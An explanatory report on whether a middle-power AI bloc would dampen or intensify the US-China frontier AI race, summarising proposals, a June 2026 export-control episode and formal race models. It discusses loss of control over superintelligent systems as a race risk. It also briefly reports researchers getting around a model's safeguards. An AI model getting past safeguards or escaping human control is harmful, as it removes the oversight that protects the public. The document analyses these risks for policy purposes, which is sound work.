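# Whether a middle-power AI bloc would dampen or intensify the race to build frontier AI

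## What is a middle-power AI bloc, and why do people disagree about its effect on the race?

A middle-power AI bloc is a proposed group of states, led by neither the United States nor China, that would pool money, computing power, researchers or diplomatic weight to gain influence over advanced AI. Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are often suggested as members. Supporters and critics disagree about how the bloc would affect the race between American and Chinese developers. Some expect it to add another competitor and speed up the race, while others expect it to support testing and shared norms and to make international limits easier to agree on.

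Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A middle power is a state other than the United States or China with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight, though people disagree about which states qualify. *Capability club*, a proposal from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), includes the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "AI bridge powers" for countries that have significant researchers, data and computing power but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone. That definition excludes a rich state with no AI sector. A third pole is stronger than a middle power because the United States and China must both plan around it, and a bloc could exist for years without becoming one.

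Racing means developing AI faster, or less carefully, than one would if rivals were not close. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three risks of a race between the two superpowers. First, at most one side can win, so a state that provokes a race may lose it. Second, a race could bring war closer. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each may expect to win a fight, and a government that fears permanent inferiority may strike early. They also see reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war, since both countries have nuclear weapons and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Third, developers in a hurry may cut safety work and lose control of systems far more intelligent than they are.

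The last of these dangers is the speculative one, and it concerns systems far more capable than those on sale today. It is also the only one that a middle power can't protect itself from by staying out of the race.

### Three projects under one name

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different projects as one:

- A frontier-building bloc pools resources to match the leading AI systems.
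- A follower bloc builds its own models but plans to stay behind the leaders.
- A standards coalition coordinates rules, testing and diplomacy, and trains no frontier models.

Critics who say a bloc would speed up the race usually have in mind one that builds frontier AI, while supporters who say it would strengthen safety norms may be thinking of a coalition that sets standards. The two groups may therefore not disagree.

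Actual proposals mix the forms. ECFR proposes a club that would pool the costs of frontier development but pursue alternative technical approaches, such as AI for robotics, that might cost less than copying the leaders. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) recommends that middle powers align their model evaluations and incident monitoring, which is standards work, but also urges Europe to step up its own frontier efforts. Following the leaders has mostly happened without a plan. Chinese developers and France's Mistral have tried to stay within some months of the leaders, but no agreement obliges them to do so.

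One popular idea fits none of the three neatly. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada calls for a coalition that would bargain for access to American models. Its members would combine Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chip-making equipment, British security expertise, and energy from Canada, France and Norway. Dada also wants Europe to become the best place for American firms to build data centres, in return for guaranteed access. More data centres would relieve a shortage that now constrains the leading developers, so the coalition could speed up the race even though it adds no new developer.

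### How large the gap is

The most quoted figures come from a November 2025 blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which puts the American share of world AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The American and Chinese figures match May 2025 data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The shares are based on a partial count of large AI chip clusters, measured by performance. The blueprint shows 1,079,000 "H100 equivalents" (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries, or about 1.4 million in total. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so even allowing for the different dates, the shares rest on a small sample.

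Newer estimates differ mainly in the details. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's records of chip ownership to estimate that China has around 11% of the world's AI chips today, measured by electrical power. For 2031, it assumes shares of 15% for China, 5% for Europe and 11% for all other countries outside the United States, leaving the United States with roughly 69%.

Ownership is a separate problem from location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A data centre in Norway owned by one of them increases the share of computing power located in Europe but does little to make Europe more independent.

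Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion. By 2026, Epoch AI described worldwide capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion a year. Spending on this scale does not guarantee a leading position. Meta plans to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, but AI Frontiers ranks its models below those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

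### The June 2026 cut-off

Until the summer of 2026 the argument for a bloc rested largely on what Washington might do. In June it did it.

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, built Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. From April it shared Mythos only with selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, it offered access to the EU, and it released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both Fable 5 and the newest Mythos model to every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably separate foreign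 users from Americans in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, Anthropic explained the controls by saying that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic added a new safeguard. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

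The episode lasted eighteen days and did little measurable damage. AI Frontiers pointed out that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout, that open models trailed by only months, and that European public services did not yet depend heavily on American models. The political effect was larger. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and politicians as far apart as Attal and Geert Wilders called for AI sovereignty. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) urged governments to use the United Nations meeting on AI that July as a foundation for middle-power cooperation. In September, McElroy's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026) interpreted Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's visit to Europe as part of the search for a workaround.

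The demand already existed before June. At Davos in January, Carney had urged middle powers to work together, and the blueprint had listed a full cut-off among the risks of dependence seven months before one happened. The June cut-off provided an example, and it led to speeches and proposals far more readily than to budgets.

It also left open which kind of bloc would have helped. In *The Moonshot*, an essay written days after the order, Leicht (2026) argues that Washington was pursuing a domestic security aim and never seriously considered its allies. AI Frontiers finds it plausible that the government wanted to stop Fable for everyone and used export controls because they were readily available. If so, a coalition built for bargaining has a problem, because bargaining power only works on a government that weighs the consequences before acting. A model trained and run in Europe, by contrast,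 would have kept working despite the order.

### The case for building at the frontier

The blueprint, whose twenty-nine authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, starts from a dilemma. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems depends on a supplier that can copy its data, raise prices, withhold the best capabilities or cut service. A state that avoids those systems falls behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues compare four options. Suppliers can cut off access to imported models. Open models, whose trained weights anyone may download, lag behind the best models, and developers could stop releasing them. National champions duplicate one another's costs and still lag. They conclude that only the fourth option, a multinational partnership, can reach the frontier at an affordable cost while its members keep control.

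The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay its own share. Training a model costs the same whether ten million people use it or a billion, so countries save money by splitting the cost. The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. It describes these figures as rough and notes that a laboratory may pay for several such projects a year.

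They also count on talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This measure is generous because it includes people such as a Canadian who has lived in California for twenty years and doesn't want to leave. The plan still assumes that the partnership can keep buying American chips.

The blueprint presents the partnership's effect on other developers as a benefit. A partnership with strong models would have leverage in negotiations over global rules, and could stop the United States or China from setting them alone. It could also start a "race-to-the-top", in which laboratories compete for scarce researchers by behaving responsibly. This is the most ambitious version of the view that a bloc would dampen the race, because the bloc would restrain others by becoming strong itself. The competition for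 researchers would only reward responsible behavior if enough of them chose employers for their ethics, and the blueprint also promises substantial salaries in case too few do.

Leicht arrives at a similar but much more expensive project from a bleaker starting point. He argues that if frontier systems bring decisive economic and military advantages, and access to American ones is unreliable, a country that wants sovereignty must own a frontier system, whatever the cost. He estimates that cost at about $500 billion over four years.

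| Item in Leicht's estimate | $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff, including shares forfeited by recruits from American laboratories | 65 |
| Rented and repurposed computing power until the new clusters open | 25 |
| Buying up existing AI companies | 25 |
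| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, though Leicht thinks they are unlikely to join at first. A company-like organisation would do the research, and a senior official from each government would handle the politics. If Washington tried to stop chip sales, the members would threaten to withhold the machines and materials that American chip supply depends on. Leicht guesses that the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch.

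Leicht offers the essay either as a plan or as a reductio ad absurdum, and says near the end that none of it will happen in the real world. It is still useful for estimating the cost. The blueprint mentions infrastructure investments in the tens of billions. Leicht's estimate for computing alone is around ten times that, because he counts the experiments, later stages of training and internal use of AI agents that accompany any single training run. The blueprint aims to save money through new methods, and cites DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht replies that the well-known low figures for Chinese models cover only the final run, and that if a less expensive method exists, a laboratory with plenty of computing power will probably find it first.

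The effect on the race depends on which cost estimate is right. If tens of billions of dollars are enough, the bloc could produce a rival to the American and Chinese developers within a few years. If it takes $500 billion, the bloc is more likely to announce a rival but not fund it enough to compete.

### The worry about another racer

The opposing view has no manifesto like these two, and one of its few plain statements comes from someone who rejects it. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht reports that AI safety advocates have mostly hesitated to support European computing and frontier models because these "might create another party to the AI race". He calls this a bad reason to hesitate, though he thinks the economic reason is sound, and he doesn't name anyone who holds this view. The safety movement is also not united, since staff of the Future of Life Institute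 and the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, which both work on AI risk, helped write the blueprint.

A bloc that succeeded in catching up could intensify the race. Rendall and colleagues write about two superpowers, but most of the mechanisms they describe would carry over. A laboratory that would spend three more months on testing when its nearest rival was far behind may not do so with a new competitor close by. Three powers would have to guess at one another's strength, because none of them can count the others' AI capabilities. Each additional project pushing towards superintelligence would also add another place where control can fail. Good intentions at the founding may not help much, since it would take unusually restrained governments to spend $500 billion on catching up and then slow down. Under Leicht's plan, the project would also have hired away American researchers partly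 for their trade secrets and threatened the American chip supply, which is a poor basis for talks about mutual restraint.

Supporters can answer that leaving middle powers weak is dangerous too. Leicht argues that uneven access to AI could set off dormant conflicts, and that countries that feel threatened enough might use their hold on the chip supply chain to halt AI development. He also concedes that middle powers in a position of strength might one day become a "third center of gravity" in decisions about advanced AI. But he thinks they would get there by pursuing their national interests, and would make safety commitments only later, if at all.

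Others would use the same leverage to stop development directly. Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI risk, have proposed that middle powers pressure the United States into restraint. Leicht says their plan includes threats to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He credits them with honesty about what the plan would require, but thinks no government would agree to it.

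### When a bloc matters

How much any of this matters depends on the technology. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), proposes two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", which is how far the leading systems outperform open-source models and other low-cost substitutes. Combining fast or slow progress with a high or low premium gives four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

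When the premium is small, building frontier models gains a bloc little. Its members can download or rent something nearly as good, and losing access to American models would be only a nuisance. Leicht similarly argues that importing models is cheaper for followers than chasing the frontier, if access stays open. When the premium is large, the cheap alternatives are no longer good enough, and the supplier gains leverage from being able to withhold its models. Any lag also matters more when progress is fast, so a year's delay is much more serious if AI agents at the leading laboratories are helping to build the next generation than if models are improving slowly.

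In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group pulls ahead and learns to stop others from copying its models, and the United States restricts access to the best of them. Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of such a regime in the events of June. The article recommends that some middle powers hold a position in the supply chain that Washington cannot do without, and says such leverage would be valuable in almost every future. The pace of progress and the size of the premium are not independent, since heavy spending on computing power may produce both rapid progress and a widening lead.

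The premium also varies by use. In June 2026 it was small for most office work but already large for some kinds of cyberdefence, so a government's security agency and its economics ministry could draw different conclusions from the same eighteen days about whether the country needs its own model.

The scheme implies that the case for a bloc that builds frontier AI is strongest when progress is fast and the premium is large, because dependence is then most damaging. But under the same conditions, the leaders have the most to lose by slowing down, and a new competitor close behind them would do the most harm.

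## Does adding a competitor make a race more dangerous?

Economists and philosophers have built several formal models of what happens when another competitor joins a technology race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which most of the later papers cite, concludes that extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. Whether that conclusion applies to a middle-power bloc depends on how close to the lead the bloc could get.

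### How teams trade safety for speed

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum *m*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk.

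A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team receives 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. One point rarely changes who wins when *m* is 10, so skill decides the race, but dropping precautions often decides it when *m* is 0.5.

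Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without being overtaken. To beat a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just below *s* minus the gap in capability. That number is also the chance that the runner-up's AI would work, so winning is worth about *s* − gap to it. Staying behind is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. The runner-up stops chasing when winning is worth no more than staying behind, which happens when *s* × *e* is no larger than the gap. The leader therefore chooses:

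leader's safety = gap ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With full enmity, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity is half as strong, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%.

### Adding a third team

Adding a team brings the top two closer together on average. If *n* teams are represented by points placed at random on a line of length *m*, the points divide the line into *n* + 1 pieces, each with an average length of *m*/(*n* + 1). The gap between the top two teams is one of these pieces, so it averages *m*/3 with two teams and *m*/4 with three.

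Teams take fewer precautions when the gap is smaller. If *m* and *e* are both 1, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 80% with four. Each additional team adds less risk than the one before, and the sixth adds only about two percentage points.

Enmity can matter more than the number of teams. Three teams with enmity (*e*) at 0.5 face an average risk of 53%, lower than the 67% for two teams with full enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, so a bloc might reduce the risk if it improved relations between the competitors. But when capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on how much the runner-up minds losing to it. A bloc on good terms with both Washington and Beijing would therefore still have to improve relations between the two.

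The result also changes with what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, and this becomes less likely as teams join. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same safety level, *m*/(*e* × *n*), again up to a maximum of 1. The formulas for the three cases give these risks of disaster:

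| What teams know | Two teams (*m* = 1, *e* = 1) | Three teams (*m* = 1, *e* = 1) | Two teams (*m* = 4, *e* = 0.5) | Three teams (*m* = 4, *e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 75% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 75% | 12% | 17% |

A third team can reduce the risk or leave it at zero when skill matters a lot and enmity is moderate. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger when nobody knows any capabilities, but their own formula for that case gives zero risk as long as *m* is at least *e* × *n*. Having no information about capabilities is the safest condition throughout, which they describe as an information hazard. Today's developers publish test results for released models but keep much of their internal work private, so the real race probably lies somewhere between the last two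 rows.

### A bloc that everyone knows is third

The formula for public capabilities contains only the gap between the leader and the runner-up. If everyone knows that a bloc is behind both of them, its entry changes neither the leader's choice nor the risk. The step from *m*/3 to *m*/4 instead assumes that the newcomer is as likely to finish first as anyone else.

Some arithmetic shows where the added risk comes from. A newcomer that joins two teams is equally likely to rank first, second or third.

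- If it ranks third, the gap at the top stays as it was.
- If it ranks first, the average gap is *m*/4 both before and after it joins.
- If it ranks second, it lands between the two existing teams, and the average gap falls from *m*/2 to *m*/4.

So in this model, the average increase in danger comes entirely from newcomers that take second place. For a middle-power bloc, that would mean overtaking China and closing in on the United States. If the chip shares that Europe 2031 assumes for 2031 are right, a bloc would need nearly every AI chip outside the United States and China to match China, and many of the countries that own those chips would not be members.

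This is reassuring about a follower bloc or a standards coalition, and it weakens the worry about a frontier-building bloc that doesn't get far. But third place is harmless partly because only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, whereas a real developer a few months behind the leaders could also lose control of a dangerous system. The race also happens in a single round, so nobody prepares for a rival that might catch up later. In Lewis Fry Richardson's older equations for arms races, by contrast, each state reacts to what its rivals build, and even a weak third party affects the race. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team gives up calmly once it no longer benefits from chasing the leader, an assumption that experiments on players who fall behind can test.

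### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) uses a model to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers identical American AI companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

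Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also prolongs the use of current systems, which carry some danger too. In Gan's main case, slowing down reduces the total risk because the extra safety knowledge more than offsets the added danger from using current systems for longer.

Companies race anyway, for two reasons. First, arriving earlier gives a company a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A year's head start makes its odds against a given rival 2.5 times as good. Second, each company ignores part of the danger it creates. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all of them, but each considers only its own loss. With three companies, each therefore takes into account only a third of the hazard that its speed adds.

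Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the reduction in accumulated hazard that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. For three racing companies, the hurdle is about 8.3%. Impatience for profits accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the ignored hazard for 0.5, and competition for the prize for 7.5. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company, the hurdle is 0.25%, because no company loses ground when all of them slow down together.

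In Gan's model, the racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months, and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best common rule lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe to 6% by cutting capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a halt. Progress continues because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year would lengthen it to 30 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

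These figures illustrate how the incentives work but are poor evidence of how fast real companies race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model's result of 69 months depends on these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes companies choose the speed that Gan assumes. The model also leaves out companies' earnings from customers along the way.

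### More companies, open research and one company's restraint

More companies race harder in Gan's main case:

| Companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 95%, the maximum possible | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at any given research share is the same however many companies there are. Each company therefore causes a smaller part of the hazard as others join, so it has less reason to care about its own contribution, and it has one more rival to take the prize from. Gan also models the case where each company adds its own fixed amount of hazard. The incentive to race is then strongest with three companies, and adding a fourth can slow each of them a little. Total risk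 still rises with each added company in all the cases he calculates, from one company to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

In this model, an added company has as much computing power as the others and equally good technology. The fourth row therefore describes a bloc that has already caught up. It is weak evidence about a bloc that is still spending to catch up.

The more surprising result is that openness can slow a race, since people often worry that publishing research speeds one up. Suppose that every company publishes all its capability findings at once. No company can get ahead, so there is no contest to win. A company that does more research also advances the frontier for everyone, which brings the benefits of early arrival and the added hazard in the same proportion. Each company therefore takes the whole hazard into account and slows to the same 0.06%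 as under a common rule. If the contest were removed but the companies still worked separately, they would slow only to 0.33%.

Gan says real releases fall short of this ideal. Delays give the publisher a head start, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals read the findings too. A middle-power bloc would be one of those foreign rivals, and it could not produce the effect alone. If it published everything while OpenAI and Anthropic published nothing, it would give up any lead it had, and the two companies would keep competing with each other as before.

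A company that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe by only part of what a common rule would. When one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. With milder limits, the share is similar.

Smaller gestures, such as a slight slowdown by one company, may even backfire. When companies are evenly matched, the others slow down in response only if the prize is large compared with the value a company keeps without winning it. The prize must be more than three times that value with three companies, and more than eight times with four. In a larger field, one company's slowdown is therefore more likely to make its rivals speed up. A bloc would also have to become an evenly matched competitor before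 its restraint could have any such effect.

### Does the newcomer bring new resources?

In Gan's model, every additional company has its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models an industry in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which slows it down. With more firms, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

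They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms still race above that level, even though building AGI then has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that if others are racing, a catastrophe will hit a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

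More money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. When there are few, extra money can make the outcome safer because firms spend some of it on safety. The effect of a rich new bloc is therefore hard to predict in general. It might raise its members' spending on safety, or it might push the race to a point where nobody expects to gain from it.

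Part of the answer is what the members would do otherwise. If Canada, France, Germany and South Korea were each going to pay for a national champion, a joint project would reduce the number of developers. Armstrong and colleagues regard encouraging teams to merge as the most useful way to get that number down. If most of these countries were going to buy American models, the joint project is an addition. (And if all the national champions would have been far behind the leaders, merging them changes little in either direction.)

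The same research offers some of the best formal support for a bloc that puts safety first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the entry of a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project designed for safety could make private competitors more careful, and a firm that credibly commits to a slower pace should lead its rivals to slow down too. But a bloc formed because its members fear being left behind will find it hard to make that commitment credible.

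Polborn reached the opposite result about the number of competitors in an earlier model, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). Each developer in the model decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any developer goes beyond an unknown limit, the catastrophe hits everyone. The risk is highest with two developers, because in a larger field a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each developer. If each developer values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and the strongest technology has a fairly weak advantage, the risk is 6.7% with two developers, 6.1% with three and 4.5% with five. With a much more decisive advantage, these figures rise to 42%, 39% and 32%.

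The improvement from a third player is small, and it requires that no player value winning more than it fears the catastrophe. The figures also describe the best outcome the players could settle on. They could always all be completely reckless instead, since a player that holds back alone loses ground without making anyone safer. Polborn also finds that the player who values victory most determines how much restraint can last. A cautious bloc would therefore not restrain a reckless leader, and a bloc more desperate to win than the United States or China would make things worse for all three. Nor would a careful competitor stay careful, because any player with stricter rules than the others does better by relaxing them.

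### When would states prefer to stop?

In all these models, competitors could agree to slow down and would often be better off if they did. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when restraint can hold without a government enforcing it. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. As that firm moves further past this limit, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes more likely.

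If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can settle into pacing, in which the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Once both firms reach the limit of what is safe, they advance at the speed of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but they do not test a third player.

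They disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. A firm that can hide its latest capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues model a race with one round, where knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners. In a continuing race, a firm that sees a rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. Today's industry looks more like the continuing race, since developers release new models every few months.

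Other studies give less reason to expect restraint. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) concludes that the race can stop only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability this would take. A model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks.

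Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when two states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, each state either pauses or races, and a state that races and wins has an assumed 15% chance of losing control of its system, based on surveys of researchers. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. However, the algebra is simple enough to check, and the thresholds for accepting a moratorium follow from the assumptions.

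The key factor is how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. One example is a race between two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and think the winner will take everything.

- If they think a loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and will race if it doesn't.
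- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser would keep 30% of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a moratorium becomes easier when losing the race is less frightening. A bloc could therefore be useful without building a frontier model if it can help guarantee that the runner-up keeps access to the benefits.

A large gap between the states creates a different problem. Suppose the leader has a 95% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It can pause and still be likely to win. The laggard can raise its own chance from 5% to 19% by racing while the leader pauses. It will join the pause only if it considers a loss of control at least 3.9 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

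They leave games with more than two states to future work but, based on Armstrong and colleagues' results, they expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium. That expectation applies most strongly to a third state with a real chance of winning. A bloc far behind would add little danger while the leaders race. But if the United States and China agreed to pause, that bloc would have the most to gain by continuing.

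## Does a competitor that starts behind speed up the race?

A middle-power bloc would start well behind the American and Chinese leaders, and formal models suggest that a distant third adds little danger. But a competitor that is behind could still make the race worse by cutting corners to catch up, or by alarming the leaders into moving faster. The best evidence on cutting corners comes from an online game played by volunteers, and the best evidence on alarming the leaders comes from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that briefly seemed to upset the industry's economics.

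### How people play when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play a simplified AI race in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned the player more in that round. Each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

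Only winners faced a risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the game, depending on the version. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved that chance. Even the 90% version was tempting, because a single Unsafe move in nine rounds would win the whole prize against a rival who always played Safe, with a 10% risk of losing it.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% version after the first results surprised them.

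The main findings are therefore exploratory, because the researchers looked for patterns after their planned tests had failed. The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. In a simple regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe) were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed regression, the effect of race position depends on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up the paper's coefficients gives these estimates:

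| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

Players who fell behind were significantly more likely to play Unsafe only when both players had just played Safe. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). After playing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of the opponent's last move and of race position both narrowly miss significance.

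The rules can explain the pattern more simply than the fear of falling behind that Fernández Domingos and Han propose. Losers face no risk, and an Unsafe move always earns 1.4 points more than a Safe one in the same round, so a player who expects to lose has good reason to play Unsafe even without fear.

The experiment also provides little evidence about a competitor that starts far behind. Both players began level, and after five rounds the gap between them could be at most 2.5 steps, which a player could still hope to close. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team gives up once chasing the leader is no longer worthwhile, and the game hardly tests that assumption. The players' copying of each other is more relevant to a bloc. If governments behave like these players, a bloc that sees the United States and China cutting corners will probably do the same, whatever its founders intended.

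### Safety rules under competitive pressure

Governments can also choose to fall behind, or change the law to catch up. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief has spread since 2022 and weakens both domestic rules and international agreements. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI and Google used similar language about global competition when advising the US government on its AI plans.

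Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and getting ahead makes a country safer. He disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he thinks it foolish to give up permanent safeguards for such a short-lived advantage. He also argues that clear rules can help companies innovate, though much of the research he cites for this concerns environmental regulation.

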